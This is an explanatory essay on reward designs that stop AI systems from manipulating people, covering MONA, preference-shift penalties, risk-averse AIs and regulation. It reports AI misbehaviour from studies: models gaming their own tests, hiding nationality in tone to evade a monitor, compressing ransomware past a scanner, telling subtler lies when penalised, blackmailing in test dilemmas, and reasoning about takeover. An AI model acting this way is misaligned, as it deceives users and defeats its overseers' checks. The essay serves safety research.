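They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. A share price is another, since deliberately moving it may be illegal.

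Let Z be the delicate variable, such as a user's interests, and let Z(a) be what her interests become after the system takes action a. An ordinary system chooses the action that maximizes

E[U(a, Z(a))]

where U is the total score and E stands for the average over chance events. In simplified notation, a path-specific objective is

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where ā is a default action that the designers choose. The action can still affect the score in other ways, but her interests take the values they would have had under the default. In the causal influence diagram, this deletes the arrows that lead from the system's action to her interests. No path to the score runs through her interests any more, so the system has no control incentive on them.

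In the earlier example of cooking and political videos, the long-run recommender showed only politics because each political video made the user more likely to click on the next. If the designers have the system calculate clicks as though her interest in politics stays at its starting value of 30%, a run of 30 political videos counts for nine clicks, compared with 15 for cooking. The system therefore shows her cooking. If an election later raises her interest in politics to 60%, the system will switch to politics, because it still responds to her current interests.

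A system that maximized only the next click would make the same choices here. The advantage of a path-specific objective is that the system can still plan ahead in ways the designers consider acceptable. For example, they might reward it for keeping users loyal through good recommendations, but not for changing their tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent calculates its score as though the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

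If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues see this flexibility as mostly an advantage, and it often would be. But although the objective removes the agent's incentive to harm the person, it gives the agent no reason to pull them out.

Designers have to decide which variables are delicate and what default to compare with. The most principled default is what would happen under a different policy they trust. They could also use a simple rule for how people's interests usually develop, or hold the interests fixed. When a system makes a series of decisions, no experiment on real users can measure the path-specific score without further assumptions. The calculation combines the videos a user actually saw with the interests she would have had if she had seen others, and nobody can observe both histories. In practice, designers need a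 simulation of the user, and errors in the simulation can make the score wrong.

### Effects that nothing rewards

Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. All three slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

None of them stopped the change, because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed their interests somewhat, and accurate recommenders changed them faster because they kept showing the same topics. The method makes a system safe only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm them.

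They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions. The experiment on X, where a feed changed people's opinions within seven weeks, gives some reason to doubt this. Designers who remove the incentive to influence people still have to check how the system affects them.

### Freezing a model of the user

The simplest way to ignore changes in a user's interests is to build a model of what she likes now. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. If she likes cooking now, getting her obsessed with politics would not increase the reward, because the model would still predict that she clicks on cooking.

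*Discovering Agents* warns that this depends on how the designers build the user model. They usually fit it to past clicks, including clicks by people whose tastes had already changed in response to recommendations. The model may therefore learn that someone who has watched four political videos will probably click on a fifth. A recommender that plans a long series of videos can then raise its predicted clicks by changing the simulated user, and the same plan may change the real one.

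Designers can detect the problem by imagining that people react differently to recommendations. If this would change the fitted model and therefore the recommender's choices, the recommender is adapting to its influence on people.

A model that holds the user's starting interests fixed avoids the problem but goes out of date. A recommender using a model from ten years ago would offer baby clothes to parents whose child is now ten. Refitting the model each month brings back some of the risk. If a recommender raises someone's interest in politics during January, February's model will include the increase. The recommender gains nothing from this if its score for January counts only that month's results. But if the score covers the whole year, or the company keeps whichever version earned the most over the year, recommenders that create profitable interests will again do better.

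### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach to long-term planning. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA instead trains the system to choose the action that maximizes

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

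Suppose a shop uses MONA to train a sales agent. A reviewer scores each email on whether it seems worth sending, and the customer's payment doesn't affect the score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on its present situation and present rewards, but none on later situations or rewards. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing what the customer believes.

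An AI trained with MONA still gains by changing what the reviewer believes. An email that looks honest to the reviewer but misleads the customer scores well. MONA prevents schemes in which one action sets up a reward for a later one, but Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent one-step tricks such as sycophancy.

An experiment with MONA used a Gemini model that had to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. Part of its reward came from passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs passed. With MONA, the model scored lower on the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of tests.

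In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

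Farquhar and colleagues also imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit and starts sending ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the money that comes in later reinforces the compression. MONA rewards the compression only as much as the overseer thinks it deserves.

### What step-by-step approval costs

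MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application, the hidden messages about nationality came back. A business that used MONA would therefore have to ignore its sales figures when it scored the agent's emails, which many owners would find hard to accept.

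The agent also can't learn strategies that the overseer fails to recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn to play such a move. Silver and Sutton noted the same limitation in human ratings and argued for learning from results instead. Which approach is better depends on whether the surprising strategies are mostly brilliant or mostly harmful. They are brilliant in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but in sales a surprising way to earn money could easily be a new kind of fraud.

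Real overseers are also worse than the ideal ones in most experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a small game in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
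| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best version | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval came from a model that estimated how likely each action was to lead to good or bad behaviour. This approval prevented cheating, but mostly because the agent rarely finished the task. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have needed more training. The result makes learned approval look difficult, but we can't yet tell how much MONA limits an agent's ability in the long run.

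### Penalizing changes in preferences

Path-specific objectives leave out a system's effect on people. Designers can also measure the effect and subtract points for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a platform could do this before it releases a new recommender.

The platform first trains a model of how users' preferences develop, using records of what it showed users and what they chose. It can then simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender and compare the result with changes that it considers safe. The researchers use two standards for comparison: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which they call natural shifts.

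The recommender's new score is the sum of three numbers, which measure how much the user would value her chosen items under her current, initial and natural preferences. Changing her tastes so that she loves what the system shows her raises the first number but tends to lower the other two.

The table shows the results for simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
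|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by giving people things that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The rise in the total isn't surprising, since the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it. The method also worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, which is more impressive. That recommender reached a total of 15.52 when the researchers tested it on the simulated users themselves.

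The learned model's estimates were less reliable for the manipulative recommender. It estimated a total of 7.17 for an unpenalized system whose true total was 3.36. It still ranked the systems correctly, but a platform relying on the estimate alone would have thought its recommender was about twice as good as it was.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and their method assumes that designers know roughly how preferences lead to choices. Real users are more complicated than simulated ones. The penalty can also backfire. A recommender rewarded only for matching people's initial preferences would be rewarded for keeping those preferences from changing, perhaps by hiding articles that might change someone's mind. Partly because of this danger, Carroll and colleagues combine several standards.

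### Letting people judge the changes

A penalty on preference change is the same for someone who discovers astronomy as for someone who slides into conspiracy theories, if their tastes move equally far from the safe ones. Teachers change what people know, and often what they enjoy. A music teacher, for example, probably hopes to change pupils' tastes. A rule against every change in preferences would forbid this kind of teaching, along with a lot of therapy.

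*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that systems should learn which changes to their preferences people want. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe app gradually got him to like mushrooms, it would change his preferences in a way he welcomed.

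Clicks don't show this difference, since people click on guilty pleasures too. A recommender could instead tell users what it thinks they like, such as 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. It could also warn them how an item might change them and ask whether they accept that, much as film classifications warn people about a film's content. People may care about the method as well as the result. Someone who wants to become more patient might welcome advice but object to an app that quietly rearranged their feed.

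To ask for this consent, a system has to predict how an item will change a person, and researchers have trouble detecting such changes even afterwards. The system could also change the person's meta-preferences first and then get genuine consent to everything else. Ashton and Franklin accept this objection but reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it probably won't change their wish to be healthy.

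If the score depends on whether people endorse how they have changed, it is another approval score, and the system gains by influencing what they endorse. To prevent this, designers could combine the two ideas by asking a user in January how she would like to change, then scoring the system against those answers all year. Nothing the system did later would affect her January answers. But she might change her mind for good reasons, and the system would keep helping her become someone she no longer wanted to be. Letting her revise the answers after a few weeks away from the app might be a reasonable compromise.

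### Preserving people's agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system that does what people intend can still harm them by changing what they intend. People with simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy. People may also feel in control when they aren't, so the researchers don't trust them to notice a loss of agency.

They define agency as having valuable goals to choose from in the future and the ability to achieve them. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the values of a person's goals, taking into account how achievable each one is. The system chooses the action a that maximizes

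A(a) + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where A(a) is how highly the system expects the person to rate the action, and each f is the value of a goal after the action. The weight w is 1 if the goal's value stays the same or rises. If it falls, w takes a different value, ζ, that penalizes the loss. The full version adds up the goals of everyone the action affects.

Suppose someone's goals are entertainment, music and friendship, and each has a value of 5. A chatbot could raise entertainment to 12 but reduce friendship to 1, which would raise the plain total from 15 to 18. If ζ is −10, the weighted total is 12 + 5 − 10, or 7, so the system has a reason to leave the friendships alone.

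However, the formula has a gap if the chatbot destroys the friendships completely, because their value would then be zero, and so would ζ times that value. The weighted total would be 17, so losing all of one's friends would score higher than losing most of them. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the loss would fix this.

Filling in the numbers would be harder, because one action can affect a huge number of goals belonging to people the system has no information about. Mitelut and colleagues admit that the full calculation is impractical and suggest checking actions against basic human rights instead, which is closer to a rule of conduct than an objective. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed simulated people's goals even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences, so they also suggest a fixed limit on how far a system can influence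 values. The simulated people were very simple, so the results illustrate how small biases can add up but don't estimate how fast real people would change.

Some valuable choices also reduce a person's options. Someone who gets married, has a child or joins a monastery gives up many other possible lives. A system that tried to keep every goal achievable might advise against all of these. Unlike meta-preferences, this approach could lead a system to overrule what a person wants for the sake of what they might want later.

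The table compares the methods.

| Method | Does it reward misleading people? | Who must specify what? | What useful work is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals without people | No, unless funders, graders or the off switch affect the score | Designers must define success so that a machine can measure it | Most sales, care and teaching |
| Predictor without goals | No, if its forecasts can't affect its training score | Developers must separate verified facts from claims | Independent action and experiments |
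| Path-specific objective | Not through the variables that designers protect | Designers must choose those variables and a default | Deliberate help with changing one's tastes |
| Frozen user model | No, if it holds starting interests fixed; possibly, if it includes people's reactions | Designers must choose the data and when to update it | Keeping up with changing tastes |
| MONA | It removes the reward for misleading customers, but not overseers | Overseers must judge each step before seeing results | Good strategies that overseers don't recognize |
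| Preference-shift penalty | Sometimes, but less if misleading people changes their preferences | Designers must decide which changes are safe | Some engagement, and welcome changes that look unsafe |
| Meta-preferences | Yes, if misleading people changes what they endorse | Users must say how they want to change | Good changes that users wouldn't have thought to ask for |
| Agency preservation | Yes, if it raises their ratings without costing them enough options | Someone must list and value people's goals | Help with commitments that close off other options |

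## Limits on how much is sought and by what means

An owner who stops rewarding a system for influencing people usually loses something, such as engagement or the use of sales figures, so shops, campaigns and platforms will probably keep scoring their systems by money, votes and ratings. They can still limit how much of these a system seeks and what it may do to get them.

### Caps and good-enough targets

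Suppose a shop scores its sales agent on monthly profit up to $10,000 and ignores anything above that. If honest selling reliably earns $10,000, a fraud that would earn $50,000 adds nothing to the score. But the agent also has no reason to look for honest ways to earn more.

A cap doesn't make fraud score worse than honesty, though, so an agent that satisfices, accepting any option that is good enough, might choose either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to such agents. Suppose the robot at a fork, which can switch itself off or settle in one of three rooms, picks at random between the two best of these four outcomes. Averaged over every way of assigning the rewards, it switches itself off a quarter of the time, as often as a robot that always picks the best.

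An agent can also go too far in making sure it reaches a capped goal. Bostrom's example is an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips, which might go on counting them forever in case it had made a mistake. A sales agent that is 99% sure of reaching its $10,000 target has an expected score of $9,900. If it can become 99.9% sure by building up a reserve or lobbying to get a competitor banned, its expected score rises by $90. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that designers could probably avoid this by rounding the estimated chance of success or subtracting a small penalty from the score for each extra action. A $100 penalty would outweigh the $90 gain, but it would discourage lobbying only if the designers counted lobbying as an extra action.

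Language models may also drift away from limits they are given. *BioBlue* (2025) tested models on tasks such as keeping two quantities near their targets. The models often did well at first, but over long interactions they shifted towards maximizing a single quantity without limit.

Another approach is to limit how hard a system searches for a high score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", using the example of a maximizer that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the plans a human trader might come up with. If one in 10,000 human plans would crash the market, the chance that the quantilizer picks such a plan is at most ten times higher, or one in 1,000. This guarantee weakens with repeated use. After 1,000 independent choices at that rate, the chance of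 at least one crash is about 63%.

The intuition behind these methods is that a system has to search harder to find a way of cheating than to find the behaviour its designers want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar argument formally. If a proxy doesn't contain an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will cause a catastrophe, but a suitably constrained agent can use the same proxy to do better than people do now. The intuition seems less reliable for sales, where a false deadline is one of the first tactics anyone would think of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also acknowledges that developers have not tested most of these methods in the most advanced systems.

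### Diminishing returns

With a cap, extra dollars are worth nothing to the system once it reaches the limit. Designers could instead make each dollar count for a little less than the one before. Such a system is risk-averse, so it will give up some expected money for certainty.

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about the resources they own. Their main example is an AI that values a wealth of w dollars at

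u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

| Wealth | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| $40 | 0.330 |
| $100 | 0.632 |
| $394 | 0.981 |
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |
| Everything in the universe | Almost exactly 1 |

Given a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, this AI takes the $40. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but its average value to the AI is half of 0.632, or 0.316, which is less than the value of a certain $40. The AI would still take some risks, such as turning down a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

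Thornley and MacAskill are mostly worried about an AI that has a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. If such an AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better option. Even if they were willing to offer that much, the AI might not believe them, and those resources could enable it to seize the rest.

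The risk-averse AI is far cheaper. Say it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a 51% chance of about $394, so the AI would prefer any larger offer to rebelling. Spread over time, $394 comes to roughly ten cents a day. A much less risk-averse AI, nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, would want about $3.94 million, which might still be a low price for the work of a very capable system.

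The deal depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than a successful takeover. Once an AI is nearly certain that it could take over, no offer will persuade it. Thornley and MacAskill hope that by then people will have paid earlier, weaker AIs to admit to their misaligned goals and help with safety research. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because it could lead an AI to steal $10 with 99% certainty rather than accept a 51% chance of $394.

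This proposal does less to prevent ordinary business misconduct, because risk aversion discourages dangerous gambles and a small lie to a customer often carries little risk. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, and their employers design bonuses that get them to take bigger risks with the fund's. Thornley and MacAskill suggest treating AIs the same way so that they stay useful. An agent that is very cautious about its own ten cents a day could then still mislead customers to increase the shop's profit, especially if nobody is likely to notice.

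### Whether training can instil the curve

Nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and correct it if it accepts, so developers have to train it to be cautious with small gambles and hope that the caution carries over to enormous ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hypothetical choices. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe option in 2% of situations with astronomically high stakes. After the best kinds of training on low-stakes choices, it did so in about 70% of them. That is a lot of carry-over, but as the researchers say, it isn't consistent enough for a failsafe.

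In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the kind of agent they wanted instead of showing it the right answers. They wrote short descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in front of them. For all four models, statements about what the agent is like worked better than procedures for what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

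Results varied widely between models. The two Gemma models adopted the character almost fully, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. Yet when the researchers changed the format, such as by hiding the gamble inside a longer piece of work, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and failed every question that tested whether it would accept a bet only slightly in its favour.

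All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. That could be a bad side effect in a business agent, because a seller that cares less about future profits has less to lose when a customer catches it cheating.

Some commercial models already behave as though they had a curve like this. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value models would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. It is reassuring that caution rises with the stakes, but the study also shows that an owner can't learn how a model will treat a large sum by watching it handle a small one.

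A deeper objection is that an AI that already wants a great deal might fake risk aversion during training, then stop when it sees a good chance of taking over. Thornley and MacAskill accept this but reply that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn early, perhaps before it can scheme, and that it doesn't matter much whether the AI wants paperclips or staples as long as it wants them in a risk-averse way. Whether that reply works depends on the order in which training produces these traits, which people can only speculate about so far.

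### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Some unintended AI desires take almost nothing to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

Suppose training has made a model want a high score from its grader. The developers could promise to record the top score at the end of every task unless they catch the model undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. The model would then have little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose. If the model also wants to be helpful, that motive might then affect its work more, especially on research that nobody can grade properly.

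This works because a score is only a record that the developers control. They could give a model whose goal is five-star ratings as many as it seeks, and it would no longer need to flatter anyone. But they can't hand out customers' actual trust or a whole country's votes, so the method suits a system whose goal is the score much better than one whose goal is the claim on human cooperation.

Redwood Research raises several objections to its own proposal. A satisfied model might put less effort into its work. Developers could test for this and perhaps train it away, but the training might also make the model harder to satisfy. Worse, if the model also has a more ambitious goal, satisfying its modest desire could free it to concentrate on taking power, much as people who no longer have to worry about food have more time to organize a rebellion. An AI much more powerful than humanity would also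 remain dangerous under the proposal.

Developers also have to find out what the model wants, and it may not tell them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice of rewards for answering a question, it said that it didn't have the kind of easily satisfied preferences the proposal describes. That might be true, or the model might have learned that admitting to such preferences looks bad.

### Rules and penalties

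Limiting how much a system seeks doesn't specify which methods it must avoid. The easiest way to specify them is to put rules in the prompt, such as "Don't invent quotes from other suppliers." Such rules can help, as the ban on coercion did in the test of AI managers, but they work only while they are in the prompt, and they don't cover tricks their writer didn't think of.

Developers can also subtract points for lying. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) objects that this turns a boundary into one more term in a sum, which the system will cross whenever the other terms are large enough. If a lie loses 20 points and a sale earns 30, the system scores higher by lying to make the sale. A large enough penalty would fix that particular problem if every lie were detected.

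Developers can penalize only the lies they detect. Suppose a sales agent can be honest, tell blatant lies or tell subtle ones, and loses 20 points for each detected lie.

| Behaviour | Extra profit | Chance of detection | Average score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | None | 0 |
| Blatant lie | 10 | 80% | −6 |
| Subtle lie | 8 | 5% | 7 |

Blatant lies score best without the penalty, but adding it makes training favour subtle ones. If the agent still tells 100 lies a week after the change, but the developers detect about 5 of them instead of about 80, they will appear to have almost eliminated lying.

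A penalty of 200 would bring the average score for a subtle lie down to −2, so honesty would score higher until the agent found a lie with less than a 4% chance of detection. Very large penalties also have a drawback, because detectors make mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags one honest email in 100, the agent loses an average of two points per honest email, and it may do best by not writing to customers at all.

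Redwood Research describes how this could go wrong over many rounds. Developers catch an AI misbehaving, train against what they caught, and get a version that is more patient or better at hiding. They repeat this until they no longer see misbehaviour. As a precaution, developers can keep at least one detector out of training as an independent audit, though this helps less if they retrain until the system passes the audit.

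Where possible, it is safer to take the decision away from the agent. For example, a shop can have ordinary software pay every valid refund, so that refunds don't depend on whether its agent is disposed to keep the money.

### Trained character

Prompts and penalties deal with particular acts. Developers also try to give a model a character that will guide it in situations nobody foresaw. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the bad option 22% of the time.

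Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and why it was refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

Next, the researchers tried examples in which a person had the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, a situation quite different from the test. This data worked as well as the best of the earlier sets with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

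In another experiment, training on documents about that account and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two models with identical later training can end up with different values if they are first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

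This is good evidence that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples of the right action do, but it doesn't establish what would happen to a model trained to make a profit. The reinforcement learning in these experiments was meant to make the model harmless, and Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Training on a sales objective that rewards undetected lies would be an example.

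Anthropic has since sounded less optimistic. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both reports can be right, because some methods can generalize much better than others and still leave large gaps. The business simulations seem to show one of these gaps, since Claude Opus 5 did well in Anthropic's audits of deception and then broke its agreements with rival sellers.

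### Making manipulation pay less

Owners and governments can also change how much a system gains from misleading people, whatever its character. Suppose a shop makes $20 on each coat, and an email with a false deadline sells ten more coats than an honest one, earning the shop $200 more. Now suppose customers can return coats for free, which costs the shop $8 per coat. If eight of the ten extra buyers return their coats, the shop makes $40 on the other two but loses $64 on the returns, so it loses $24 overall by lying. An honest email that leads to few returns still makes money. In the European Union, people who buy online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason.

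Refunds work only if customers regret the purchase in time and actually get their money, which the vending agents often kept.

Disclosure is a seemingly milder remedy that can make the problem worse. A booking assistant, for example, could tell customers that it earns a commission on train tickets. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

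Liability falls directly on the owner. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that has to pay for its agent's false statements has a reason to look for them. The threat of liability is much weaker against an anonymous operator or a company with no money.

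Platforms can also change what earns attention. Suppose 80 members of one party and 20 of another rate two posts. An attack on the smaller party pleases 75 members of the larger party and one of the smaller, while an informative post pleases 52 of the larger and 13 of the smaller. Ranking by total approval puts the attack first, by 76 to 65. If the platform instead multiplies the two groups' approval rates, the informative post ranks first, by 0.42 to 0.05.

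X uses a similar idea in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to posts. It fits each rating of a note to the formula

rating = average + leniency of the rater + helpfulness of the note + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

and publishes notes with a high enough helpfulness term. The last term absorbs any support that comes from raters and notes leaning the same way, so pleasing one side isn't enough. A writer can still do well with a falsehood that both sides believe.

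Some auctions remove the reward for lying about how much an item is worth to the bidder. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $100 to an agent and its only rival bids $80, the agent wins by bidding $100 and pays $80. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price and could lose it the painting. Bidding more would change the outcome only if it beat a rival who had bid over $100, and the agent would then overpay. So whatever the rival bids, the agent can't do better than to bid honestly.

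However, the price now depends on the rival's beliefs. If the agent spreads a rumour that the painting is a fake and the rival's bid drops to $50, the agent saves $30. The agent gains nothing by misstating its own valuation, but it can gain by misleading other bidders about what the painting is worth. The auction also needs an honest auctioneer, since a seller can raise the price with fake bids.

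### What the law forbids now

Much of the conduct in the business simulations would be illegal whether a person or a program did it. Competition law forbids sellers to agree on prices, and EU consumer law has long banned false claims that an offer is about to end. Enforcement is harder when two pricing programs reach high prices without an agreement. Legislators can avoid this problem by banning a tool, as New York State did in 2025 when it passed a law against landlords setting rents with software that coordinates rents across different owners.

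The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

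A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to distort people's behaviour, because the ban applies if that is a system's objective *or* its effect. This mostly avoids the question of whether a program can have intentions. The requirement of significant harm limits the ban much more. The ban would probably cover an AI that talks a confused pensioner out of her savings, but probably not one that uses a false deadline to sell a slightly overpriced coat, which would fall under ordinary consumer law.

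An amendment that took effect in July 2026 left these bans in place but delayed other parts of the Act. The Act treats AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and their providers will have to assess risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported that the amendment postponed them to December 2027 for a group of high-risk systems that includes those aimed at voters. Until then, campaigns in Europe can use systems that don't meet the requirements, as long as they comply with the bans and with other laws on elections, advertising and personal data.
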